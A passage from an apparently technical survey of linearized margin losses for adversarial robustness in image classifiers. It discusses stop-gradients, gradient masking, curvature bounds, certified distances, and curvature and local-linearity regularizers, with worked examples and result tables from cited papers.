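The denominator of the linearized margin contains the difference between two logit gradients, so penalizing those differences might seem a better choice. Hein and Andriushchenko had proposed such a penalty, summed over all pairs of classes. In the tests by Jakubovitz and Giryes it did worse, with DeepFool perturbations of 29.0% on MNIST and 2.08% on CIFAR-10. They also found it too slow for CIFAR-100, which has 4,950 pairs of classes. But the two penalties are closely related. If $J_k$ is the gradient of logit k and there are K classes, then

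$$\sum_{k,j} \|J_k - J_j\|_2^2 = 2K\,\|J\|_F^2 - 2\,\Big\|\sum_k J_k\Big\|_2^2.$$

The last term measures a change common to all the logits, which does not affect the boundary. The geometry therefore does not explain the Jacobian penalty's advantage, which may come from the square root or the choice of λ. The identity also means that K gradients are enough to compute either penalty, so the pairwise version need not be slow.

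Jakubovitz and Giryes also tried penalizing the Jacobian of an earlier layer's outputs with respect to the input. On MNIST, the average DeepFool perturbation was 28.2% with the penalty on the second-to-last layer and 23.2% with it one layer earlier, not far above the undefended network's 20.7%. They suggest that the weights of the later layers, which the penalty doesn't cover, can change to compensate.

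## Can the loss fall while the boundary stays put?

The one-step loss falls when the linearized margins of the training examples rise, even if their true distances to the boundary do not. A network can raise these margin estimates by changing its logits near the training points without moving the boundary. The stop-gradient adds a separate problem, because the weight update no longer follows the gradient of those estimates.

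### What the stop-gradient leaves out

Write the linearized margin as m = g/n, where g is the logit gap at a training point and n is the dual norm of the gap's input gradient. Both depend on the weights θ, so the quotient rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta m = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta g \;-\; \frac{g}{n^2}\,\nabla_\theta n.$$

The first term widens the gap, and the second flattens the slope. A stop-gradient on n removes the second term, leaving the gradient of an ordinary logit gap, weighted by 1/n for each example.

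For a linear classifier without a bias, this does little harm. Take w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), so that g = 10, n = 5 and m = 2. The gradient of g with respect to w is x, and the gradient of n is w/5 = (0.6, 0.8). The two versions of the weight gradient are

$$\text{full: } (0.4,\, 0.2) - 0.4\,(0.6,\, 0.8) = (0.16,\, -0.12), \qquad \text{truncated: } (0.4,\, 0.2).$$

The full and truncated gradients differ by (0.24, 0.32), which is 0.08w. Adding a positive multiple of w to the weights makes the logits larger but doesn't move the boundary. The full gradient is perpendicular to w, so a small step along it only turns the boundary. A step along the truncated gradient turns the boundary in the same direction but also enlarges the weights.

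Inflating w still makes the boundary turn more slowly. With plain gradient descent, the angle the boundary turns in one step is proportional to 1/‖w‖², so doubling the length of w cuts that angle to a quarter.

The weights of deep networks grow in the same way. In a homogeneous network of degree L, the dot product of the truncated gradient of m with the weights is Lm, which is positive for every correctly classified example. The full gradient's dot product with the weights is zero, because rescaling the weights doesn't change m.

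### Why the missing term matters in a deep network

In the linear example, n depends only on the length of w. In a deep network, n also depends on how the layers combine around the training point, so the deleted term can contain information about where the boundary is.

Suppose the input is a single number, the training point is x = 1, and the logit gap comes from one hidden ReLU:

$$g(x) = c - s \max\{0,\; 1.1 - x\}, \qquad c = 1.2,\; s = 2.$$

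The gap at the training point is 1 and the slope is 2, so the estimated distance is 0.5. The estimate is exact because the gap falls in a straight line to zero at x = 0.5. Lowering s to 1 would flatten the slope and move the boundary to x = −0.1, increasing the distance to 1.1.

The derivative of the distance with respect to s is −0.30, which matches the full gradient of the estimate. The truncated gradient gives −0.05, because changing s hardly affects the gap at the training point. For c, both gradients give 0.5. An update with the stop-gradient therefore mostly raises c and changes s only slightly. The two updates differ by more than a rescaling of the weights.

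In *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) make the same objection in general terms. They argue that if no gradient flows through the input gradient, the regularizer only enlarges normalized logits, which influences distances in the input space less effectively.

### Two tests on MNIST with different answers

Yan and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a fully connected ReLU network. They trained it with cross-entropy alone and then with their margin regularizer, both with and without the derivative of the input gradient. Each figure is the mean of five runs.

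| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 1.79% |
| Regularizer with stop-gradient | 1.46% |
| Regularizer with full gradients | 0.90% |

The standard deviations were 0.06 points or less, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The stop-gradient version achieved only 37% of the improvement. Yan and colleagues also tried a one-step loss with a threshold, modelled on Elsayed and colleagues' loss, and its error was above 1.46%.

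Elsayed and colleagues had made a similar comparison on MNIST and reported a minimal difference in accuracy, without giving figures. They kept the stop-gradient because full gradients needed much more GPU memory. The two set-ups differ in almost every respect:

| | Yan and colleagues | Elsayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | Two fully connected | Two convolutional, two fully connected |
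| Distance estimate | DeepFool, up to six steps | One step |
| Correctly classified images in the margin term | Only those nearest the boundary in each batch | All those below the threshold |
| Penalty | Exponential | Hinge |
| Optimizer | Gradient descent with momentum | RMSProp |
| Error with cross-entropy alone | 1.79% | 0.6% |
| Lowest error with the margin term | 0.90% | 0.6% |

The last two rows probably explain most of the disagreement. In the experiments of Elsayed and colleagues, accuracy on the full MNIST training set was 99.4% both with and without the margin loss, so dropping part of that loss's gradient is unlikely to make a visible difference. An error of 0.6% is 60 images out of 10,000, and sampling alone gives that figure a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points. A harder task, such as training with wrong labels, would have been a better test.

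The optimizer may also matter. RMSProp divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so its steps don't shrink as the weights grow. Inflated weights therefore slow RMSProp less than they slow gradient descent.

The test by Yan and colleagues also has weaknesses. They were evaluating part of their own method. They describe searching for the best regularizer settings with full gradients but mention no separate search for the stop-gradient version, so some of the difference could come from settings that suited one version better. They also compared the two versions only by test error. With full gradients, the average DeepFool distance on the test images rose from 0.76 to 1.90, but they don't report this distance for the stop-gradient version. The result is good evidence that the missing term can improve accuracy, but only indirect evidence that it moves the boundary.

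### Bending the logits

Even the full gradient is the gradient of an estimate, and some changes to a network raise the estimate without moving the boundary. With two classes, suppose the network replaces its logit gap g by the signed square root, $h = \mathrm{sign}(g)\sqrt{|g|}$. Every input keeps its label, and h is zero exactly where g is zero. For a correctly classified input, the chain rule gives

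$$\frac{h}{\|\nabla h\|_q} = \frac{\sqrt{g}}{\|\nabla g\|_q / (2\sqrt{g})} = \frac{2g}{\|\nabla g\|_q}.$$

The linearized margin has doubled at every such input. For γ = 0.25, an input whose estimated distance was 0.15 had a penalty of 0.10. Its estimated distance is now 0.30, so its penalty is zero.

More generally, let h = φ(g) for any smooth increasing function φ with φ(0) = 0. The linearized margin is then multiplied by

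$$\frac{\varphi(g)}{g\,\varphi'(g)}.$$

If φ only rescales the gap, this factor is 1, and that invariance made the ratio attractive. But a signed cube root gives a factor of 3, and a signed k-th root gives k, so increasing k can make the estimate arbitrarily large. The softmax probabilities discussed earlier give a factor of sinh(g)/g.

Adding cross-entropy doesn't prevent the loss from falling while the boundary stays put. If every training example has a gap of 4, replacing g by $2\sqrt{g}$ leaves every gap at 4 and halves its slope. Cross-entropy stays the same, but the linearized distances double, so the margin term falls. Misclassified inputs partly offset this, because doubling a negative margin raises its penalty, but few of them remain once a network fits its training data.

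A network with finite weights can't copy the square root exactly, since it is infinitely steep at zero. It doesn't need to, because the loss depends on the gap and its slope only at the training points. One ReLU near a training point is enough. Let the training point again be x = 1, and let

$$g(x) = x + b \max\{0,\; x - 0.9\}.$$

For any b above −1, the only boundary is at x = 0, so the true distance is 1. At b = 0 the estimate is also 1. At b = −0.9 the gap is 0.91 and the slope is 0.1, so the estimate is 9.1. The ReLU makes the gap nearly flat around the training point, but just outside that region the gap still falls at its original rate.

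Training with the full gradient leads to this shelf. At b = 0 the derivative of the estimate with respect to b is −0.9, so training lowers b. The truncated derivative is +0.1, so training with the stop-gradient raises b, which makes the estimate too small. The term that the stop-gradient deletes helped to move the boundary in the earlier example, but here it only makes the estimate less accurate. A gradient taken at the training point can't distinguish the two cases, because they differ only between that point and the boundary. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, therefore differentiate the distance at the nearest boundary point.

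*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) applies the same estimate to hidden layers and also notes that such distances are easy to increase without significantly changing how a classifier separates the classes. It therefore divides them by a measure of how widely the layer's activations vary. This corrects for rescaled activations but not for nonlinear changes to the logits, which can occur while the activations stay the same.

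### Gradient masking as a way to lower the loss

A flat region around each training point is a form of gradient masking. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, points out that networks can acquire masking in training even when no design feature is obviously to blame, though researchers often describe it as a flaw in a defence's design. A loss that contains the input gradient can therefore fall because the boundary has moved farther away, making the network more robust, or only because masking has made the gradient less useful.

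The clearest evidence that training can lower the loss without moving the boundary comes from adversarial training with one-step attacks, which also relies on a linear approximation at the data point. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) shows that a sufficiently flexible network can minimize this loss either by resisting all the permitted perturbations or by becoming so curved near the data that the one-step attack finds only weak ones. The paper compares the second outcome to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective without doing what the designer wanted. This outcome is possible because the same weights determine both the classifier and the quality of the attack. The linearized margin has the same weakness, with or without a stop-gradient.

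Tramèr and colleagues found this outcome in an ImageNet network that Kurakin and others had trained on one-step attacks. The one-step attack's direction had become a poor guide to the worst perturbation. Its average cosine similarity with the direction from an iterated attack was 0.02, compared with 0.13 for an ordinary network. The trained network misclassified 26.6% of images under one-step perturbations computed on itself, and 36.3% under those computed on an undefended network.

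A CIFAR-10 network that Gomes trained on FGSM examples with a limit of 16/255 is a more extreme case. It correctly classified 71% of unperturbed test images, 77% of images with an FGSM perturbation of 8/255, and none after PGD with the same limit.

These networks were not flat around the data. In the one that Tramèr and colleagues examined, the average gradient norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network. A linearized margin loss pushes the norm down, so any masking it caused would more likely look like the shelf. A test that checks only for unusually large gradients would miss that kind of masking.

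Weight inflation can mask gradients too. Many attacks follow the gradient of cross-entropy, which shrinks exponentially as the logit gap grows. With two classes and a gap of 110, the gradient is proportional to about $10^{-48}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, however close the boundary is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost all entries of its gradients were zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD much more effective.

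The stop-gradient encourages this growth in the logits. That may be one reason the one-step networks of Brooks and colleagues withstood a cross-entropy attack on up to 49% of test images but almost never withstood the full AutoAttack.

A loss can contain an input gradient without causing masking. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalized the l1 norm of the cross-entropy gradient at unperturbed ImageNet images, without a stop-gradient. Their transformer classified 51.6% of test images correctly under AutoAttack with perturbations limited to 4/255, compared with 56.1% after adversarial training and 0% after ordinary training. Masking is unlikely to explain this robustness, because AutoAttack includes a search that uses no gradients. A training step took about 2.5 times as long as an ordinary one, but less than two-thirds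 as long as a step of adversarial training.

The result depended on the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues repeated the experiment on a ResNet-50 with its original ReLUs and with two similar activations that have no sharp corner, GELUs and SiLUs. The GELU version became about as robust as with adversarial training. The ReLU version lost much of its ordinary accuracy and gained almost no robustness. It failed to fit the objective rather than falsely appearing robust, so this result doesn't show that the network formed shelves. But smooth activations also make shelves harder to form, because the slope can't jump just beyond a training point. Elsayed and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and Brooks and colleagues all used networks with ReLUs.

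## How far from a data point does the linear estimate hold?

The linearized margin can be wrong even in a network that was never trained to raise it. It assumes that the logit gap keeps its initial slope all the way to the boundary. If the slope changes, the estimate is off, usually by more when the boundary is farther away. A circular boundary shows this clearly because the true distance to it has a simple formula.

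### A boundary with a known distance

Suppose an input has two coordinates and the logit gap is $g(x) = 1 - \|x\|_2^2$. The true class wins inside the circle of radius 1, and the circle is the decision boundary. At radius r, the gap is 1 − r² and its gradient has length 2r, so

$$\text{estimated distance} = \frac{|1-r^2|}{2r}, \qquad \text{true distance} = |1-r|.$$

| Radius | Gap | Gradient length | Estimated distance | True distance |
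|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 0.106 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | 4 | 0.75 | 1 |

Inside the circle, the gap falls increasingly fast toward the boundary. The tangent keeps the gentler initial slope, so it reaches zero too late and overestimates the distance. Outside the circle, the slope becomes gentler toward the boundary, so the tangent reaches zero too early and underestimates the distance. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. The point at radius 2 is misclassified, but swapping the two classes would make it correctly classified without changing the true or estimated distance.

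For a circle of radius R and a point inside it at distance d from the boundary, the estimate is too large by a fraction

$$\frac{d}{2(R-d)}.$$

This is about 1% when d is 2% of the radius, and 50% when the point is halfway to the centre.

This error comes from the changing slope of the gap, not the round shape of the boundary. The function $1 - \|x\|_2$ has the same boundary, but its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at the centre, so its linearized margin is exact. For both functions, the gradient points along the shortest path to the circle, so only the step length can be wrong, whereas in a deep network the direction can be wrong too.

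### A lower bound from limited curvature

The Hessian of the gap is the matrix of its second derivatives. If its norm is at most M everywhere, the gradient changes by at most M per unit of l2 distance. Let g be the gap at the data point and n the l2 norm of its gradient there. Taylor's theorem then gives, for any step δ,

$$g(x+\delta) \ge g - n\|\delta\|_2 - \frac{M}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

At a tie the left-hand side is zero, so the distance d to the nearest tie satisfies $\frac{M}{2}d^2 + nd - g \ge 0$. Solving for d gives

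$$d \ge \frac{-n + \sqrt{n^2 + 2Mg}}{M}.$$

For the circle, M is 2. At radius 0.5 the bound is (−1 + √(1 + 3))/2 = 0.5, which is the true distance. The bound is also exact everywhere else inside the circle, including the centre, where the linear estimate is infinite. At radius 2, with the classes swapped, the bound is 0.65. This is a valid lower bound, but further from the true distance of 1 than the linear estimate of 0.75, because the formula assumes that the slope steepens as fast as M allows.

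The same limit on curvature also gives an upper bound. Along the gradient's direction, the gap after a step of length t is at most g − nt + Mt²/2. If 2Mg ≤ n², this reaches zero, so

$$d \le \frac{n - \sqrt{n^2 - 2Mg}}{M}.$$

Let m = g/n be the linearized margin. The two bounds together imply that if m is a tenth of n/M, the true distance is between 95% and 106% of m. If m is half of n/M, the range is 83% to 200%. If m is larger than that, this argument gives no upper limit on the true distance. Rescaling the logits multiplies n and M by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison between m and n/M.

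A network can't raise the lower bound above the true distance by flattening the gap around a training point. In the earlier shelf example, the gap was 0.91 and the slope was 0.1, so the linear estimate was 9.1, while the true distance was 1. If the slope changes steadily from 1 to 0.1 over an interval of length 0.1, then M is 9 and the lower bound is 0.44.

### Certificates built on the bound

To use this bound as a guarantee, one needs a value of M that provably holds for the whole network. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, compute one from the weights of networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid. They then solve an optimization problem instead of using the closed formula. For a fixed η, they minimize

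$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x' - x\|_2^2 + \eta \, g(x')$$

over all inputs x′. The minimum is never more than half the squared distance to the boundary, because g is zero there. If η is between 0 and 1/M, the problem is convex, so gradient descent can find the minimum. The best value of η gives a lower bound on the distance that is at least as good as the closed formula with the same M, because it uses the actual gap instead of the worst one that M permits. If the minimizing point lies on the boundary, it is provably the nearest boundary point.

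The weak point is M. For networks with more than two layers, Singla and Feizi calculate it by multiplying norms of the layers' weight matrices, and the result becomes much too large as depth increases, so they also penalize M during training. The table shows results for MNIST networks with 1,024 sigmoid units per layer. The experiments in the last column used a stronger penalty than those in the third.

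| Layers | Mean certified distance, ordinary training | Mean certified distance, with penalty | Nearest point proved, ordinary training | Nearest point proved, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.847 | 2.24% | 44.17% |
| 3 | 0.069 | 1.078 | 0.12% | 22.59% |
| 4 | 0.005 | 1.053 | 0.01% | 19.53% |

Without the penalty, the certified distance is about a hundred times smaller for a four-layer network than for a two-layer one. Adding the penalty keeps the certificates useful but modestly reduces accuracy. The weaker penalty lowered the four-layer network's accuracy from 98.39% to 97.41%, and the stronger one lowered it from 98.22% to 95.24% in a separate run.

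*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) avoids some of this growth by changing the architecture. If no layer can increase the l2 distance between two inputs, the curvature bound for the whole network is the sum of the layers' bounds.

### Inside one linear region of a ReLU network

A ReLU network has no finite M because its slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Between these jumps the network is linear, so the linearized margin is the exact distance if the nearest tie lies strictly inside the same linear region as the data point.

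The distance from x to the edge of the region is easy to compute. Within the region, the input $z_i$ to each ReLU is a linear function of x, so that unit would switch at a distance of $|z_i| / \|\nabla z_i\|_2$. This is the formula for the linearized margin with $z_i$ in place of the logit gap. The smallest of these ratios is the distance to the edge. The linearized margin of the nearest class is exact if it is smaller than this distance. If it is larger, the distance to the edge is a lower bound on the true distance to the decision boundary.

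For ordinary networks this lower bound is usually too small to be useful. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) gives an example where the regions were too small for meaningful guarantees even in a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained on 128 points. Larger networks have many more units that could switch. As a rough illustration, if 10,000 units had switching distances spread evenly and independently between 0 and 10, the smallest distance would average about 0.001. By comparison, changing every intensity of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is a step of length 1.74.

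Training can enlarge the linear regions. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) adapts the support vector machine's objective to push the region's edges away from each data point. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks* pushes away both the edges and the decision boundary. It includes several of the nearest edges instead of only the closest, much as the sum over wrong classes includes more than the nearest class.

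The estimate can still be accurate outside the region. When one unit among thousands switches, the gradient may change only slightly, and the estimate's accuracy depends on the total change on the way to the boundary. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) therefore measures curvature by how much the gradient changes over a short but finite step. The exact Hessian of a ReLU network's logits is zero almost everywhere, which would wrongly suggest that the network has no curvature.

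How far the linear estimate holds also depends on the direction. *Neural Expansion* (2026) compares the last hidden layer's activations with their linear prediction in a fully connected MNIST network. After training, the prediction held about three times as far in the directions that affected the activations least as in those that affected them most. The gradient of a logit gap lies mainly in the sensitive directions, so the linearized margin extrapolates along directions where the prediction fails soonest. The prediction counts as good if its cosine similarity with the true activations is at least 0.95. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the test could miss errors like those in the circle example, where the direction was right but the length was wrong.

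### Comparisons with a strong search

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) come closest to testing the estimate directly, in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*. For each wrong class, they compute the gradient of the logit gap at the data point and follow it in a straight line until the gap reaches zero. They then compare the shortest of these distances with the distance found by a search that needs much more computation, taking up to 10,000 gradient steps for each setting of a penalty weight and tuning that weight by bisection.

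The linearized margin uses the same line but only estimates where the gap reaches zero, by taking the first step of Newton's method along it. The experiment follows the line all the way to the boundary, which removes the error in length and isolates the error in direction.

The table gives average l2 distances. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs. Input scale differs between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

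| Data | Strong search | Along the gradient line | Ratio | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.33 | 1.65 | 1.24 | 1.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.42 | 0.74 | 1.78 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 2.22 | 0.72 |
| GTSRB | 2.62 | 3.67 | 1.40 | 3.14 |

On CIFAR-10, following the gradient from the data point reached a boundary 2.22 times as far away as the one the strong search found. If the boundary were flat, that ratio would mean that the gradient pointed about 63 degrees away from the shortest path. For MNIST, the angle would be 36 degrees. The strong search gives only an upper bound on the true distance, so the real errors may be larger.

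These ratios don't apply directly to the linearized margin. The distance along the line is never shorter than the true distance, but the linearized margin can be too short, so an error in length might partly cancel the error in direction. A one-step loss could then estimate the distance reasonably well on average while moving the wrong part of the boundary.

DeepFool repeats the linearization, which corrects some of the error on three of the four datasets, but it still overshoots. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports a median distance of 0.15 for DeepFool and 0.10 for an improved version of the algorithm on another CIFAR-10 network.

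Brau and colleagues also prove that, for a smooth gap function, the distance to the boundary along the gradient line is at most 1.46 times the true distance within a zone around the boundary. The zone's width is at least 0.135 times the ratio of the smallest gradient norm near the boundary to the largest Hessian norm there. The same kind of ratio, n/M, controls the error of the linearized margin.

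These norms are hard to bound for a real network, so the width was estimated from test images as the smallest true distance at which the factor of 1.46 failed.

| Data | Distance at which the factor first failed | Average distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.59 | 1.33 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| GTSRB | 0.58 | 2.62 |

The average image is thus two to five times too far from the boundary for this result to apply. The estimated widths aren't guarantees either. When Brau and colleagues attacked the networks, they found one image in Fashion-MNIST and one in CIFAR-10 for which the result failed within the estimated width.

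Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared FGSM, an attack that uses one gradient, with PGD, which uses many. With perturbations limited to 4/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 38.0% of images correctly after FGSM but only 0.2% after 20 steps of PGD, so one gradient at the data point was a poor guide to the worst perturbation over this distance. After 20 epochs of further training on DeepFool examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The gap had shrunk from about 38 percentage points to 4, which means a single gradient had become much more informative.

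### How adversarial training changes the curvature

The smaller gap between attacks suggests that adversarial training makes the network closer to linear around the data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues confirmed this by estimating the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss at 100 test images. A few eigenvalues were very large in the original network, and adversarial training made them much smaller.

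They also derived the square-root lower bound from the previous pages for cross-entropy, assuming the loss is approximately quadratic near the data point. Their formula replaces the logit gap with the amount the loss must rise before the label changes. They also derived an upper bound, which equals the lower bound when the gradient points exactly along the direction of greatest curvature. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average cosine similarity between these two directions was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. After adversarial training it was 0.90. The remaining curvature therefore acts mostly along the gradient, as the lower bound assumes, so the bound isn't overly pessimistic.

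In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the decision boundary on CIFAR-10. They found that adversarial training flattens the boundary and moves it farther from the data points. They compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 100 test images that both classified correctly. A perturbation of l2 length 0.25 was enough to change the predicted class of 98 images for the ordinary network and 12 for the adversarially trained one.

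Paiton and colleagues found that in ordinary networks the boundary near an image tended to have negative mean curvature, so it bends away from the image. A step in a slightly wrong direction must then travel further than it would to reach a flat boundary. This fits the overshoot that Brau and colleagues measured, although Paiton and colleagues measured curvature in different networks, which used smooth ELU activations. The curvature was much stronger in directions where the boundary is close than in random directions, so a test with random perturbations would make the network look more linear than it is where the margin is smallest.

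The boundary is close in many directions. After finding the nearest boundary point for an image, Paiton and colleagues searched for the next one in a perpendicular direction, and so on. In the tenth direction, a step of length 0.25 still made the ordinary network misclassify 89 of the 100 images. A gradient that misses the shortest path can therefore still lead to a boundary point that isn't much further away. But if a loss moves the boundary back in one direction, the boundary is still almost as close in many others.

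In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) observed that in networks trained well past their best test loss, the gradient of cross-entropy often vanished far from the boundary, and the computer frequently rounded it to zero. They recommend against using FGSM to measure distances there. Part of this effect comes from saturated probabilities, which the linearized margin avoids by using logits. But if the logit gap levels off, its gradient also becomes small and the estimated distance becomes too large, as at the centre of the circle.

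### Training a network to be locally linear

If lower curvature made networks robust, penalizing it directly should work without adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this with a method they call curvature regularization (CURE). It adds to the cross-entropy loss ℓ a multiple of

$$\|\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\|_2^2,$$

where z is a unit vector in the direction of the FGSM step and h sets the distance over which the gradient should stay constant. The penalty needs two backward passes, whereas adversarial training with a strong attack needs around ten. They applied it for 20 epochs to networks that had already gone through ordinary training. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

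| Network | Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28×10 | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-28×10 | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet-28×10 | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training, which supports the view that reduced curvature is a cause of that robustness and not just a side effect. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain CURE's result. The larger network's robust accuracy fell only to 41.1% under 100 PGD steps, and an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients was weaker, reducing accuracy only to 44.5%.

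Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure linearity over the whole permitted region instead of along one short step. Their measure is the largest error of the tangent to the loss:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} |\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla \ell(x)|.$$

They first used γ to examine adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. With only one or two PGD steps per training example, γ was around 10. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3, so the tangent provided almost no information about the loss nearby. Both networks had a robust accuracy of 0%. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and robust accuracy rose to about 46%. Training with the weaker attacks had thus produced the highly curved networks that Tramèr and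 colleagues warned about.

The local linearity regularizer (LLR) adds two terms to the training loss. The first is γ, the largest error of the linear estimate near the data point. The second is the change in loss that the gradient predicts at the point where that error occurs. Finding this point takes an inner search like the one in adversarial training, but a short search is enough. With a two-step search and the γ term alone, the network reached 44.5% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for two-step adversarial training. The regularizer makes the loss easier to search, so a short search remains useful throughout training.

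Qin and colleagues compared LLR with other methods under a stronger attack that targets every wrong class in turn. All the networks in the table are WideResNet-40-8 with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness.

| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | 84.45% | 45.51% |
| Adversarial | 85.27% | 49.79% |
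| TRADES | 88.11% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 52.81% |

CURE's lower score may be partly due to its penalty, which covers little of the permitted region. The penalty limits how much the gradient changes over one step in one direction, while LLR searches the whole region for the worst error.

Neither method guarantees an accurate linearized margin, because both make the cross-entropy loss linear rather than the logit gap. With two classes, cross-entropy is almost flat when the gap is large, so γ can be small even if the gap curves considerably. The one-step margin loss has no term that keeps its estimate accurate. A penalty like γ on the logit gap would be a natural addition, but searching for the worst error would make the loss slower to compute.

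The size of the region also limits how well this kind of training works. On ImageNet with a limit of 4/255, LLR reached a robust accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. At 16/255, LLR needed ten search steps instead of two, its robust accuracy was only 6.1%, and its ordinary accuracy fell from 72.7% to 51.2%. Adversarial training had a similar robust accuracy at 16/255, 6.3%. Qin and colleagues suspect that this limit is too large, since the perturbed images visibly contained parts of objects from other classes.

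## What does a margin at a hidden layer measure?

The formula for the linearized margin works at any layer of a network, because the layers above it form a classifier in their own right. The input to that classifier is the layer's list of activations. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the activations of layer ℓ for the input x, with $h_0(x) = x$. The linearized hidden-layer margin for a wrong class j is then

$$m_j^{\ell}(x) = \frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{\|\nabla_{h_\ell} z_y(x) - \nabla_{h_\ell} z_j(x)\|_q}.$$

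A margin at a hidden layer estimates how far that layer's activations, rather than the pixel intensities, must move before classes y and j tie. The logit gap in the numerator is the same at every layer, and only the gradient differs. The backward pass to the input also computes the gradients at the hidden layers, so adding more layers to the loss takes little extra computation.

Elsayed and colleagues sum their hinge penalty over a chosen set of layers, each with its own threshold:

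$$\sum_{\ell} \mathop{A}_{j \neq y} \max\{0,\; \gamma_\ell - m_j^{\ell}(x)\}.$$

A margin loss applied at every layer treats each layer's activations as a representation of the data for the rest of the network, and is meant to keep the decision boundary far from the data in every representation.

At the last hidden layer, the formula is exact because the logits are linear in that layer's activations. At the logits, the gradient of the gap is 1 for class y and −1 for class j, so the l2 margin is the gap divided by √2. A penalty there is an ordinary hinge loss on the logit gap, and scaling up the logits lowers the loss.

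Even when computed exactly, a margin at a hidden layer measures distance between activations, not between images. ReLU activations can't be negative, for example, so the nearest point where two classes tie may be one that no input can produce.

### From hidden distance to input distance

Suppose the layers below ℓ have Lipschitz constant κ, so that moving the input by one unit moves the activations by at most κ units. Let D be the true distance from $h_\ell(x)$ to the nearest tie in activation space. Any input x′ on the decision boundary has activations at a tie, so

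$$D \le \|h_\ell(x') - h_\ell(x)\| \le \kappa \, \|x' - x\|.$$

Taking x′ to be the nearest boundary point gives

$$d(x) \ge \frac{D}{\kappa}.$$

A hidden distance D of 5 guarantees an input margin of 0.5 if κ is 10, but only 0.005 if κ is 1,000. The loss contains no term for κ, so training can raise D and κ together and leave the guarantee unchanged. The loss also raises a linear estimate of D, which may be larger than D at layers below the last hidden layer.

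*Neural Expansion* gives a version of this bound for the last hidden layer. Let g be the smallest logit gap, W the last layer's weight matrix and C the number of classes. Let σ₁ be the largest singular value of the Jacobian of the activations with respect to the input, which is the factor by which the activations change in the most sensitive input direction. Any perturbation that changes the predicted class then has an l2 length of at least

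$$\frac{g - \delta}{\sqrt{C}\,\|W\|\,\sigma_1},$$

where δ limits the error of the linear approximation. In a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 input dimensions, only 10 to 15 singular values were clearly above zero. The activations therefore responded to very few input directions, and the bound depends on the most sensitive of these.

### Expansion that the output never uses

The direction in which a hidden layer is most sensitive may have little to do with the decision. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sensitivity in a two-class network whose logit gap is g = v · h + b, where h is the activation vector of the last hidden layer. The hidden expansion Λ_H is the largest factor by which the layers below can stretch a tiny input change. The task-visible expansion Λ_T measures only the stretching along v, the one direction in activation space that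 affects the gap.

The hidden-layer margin here is |g|/‖v‖, and the linearized input margin is

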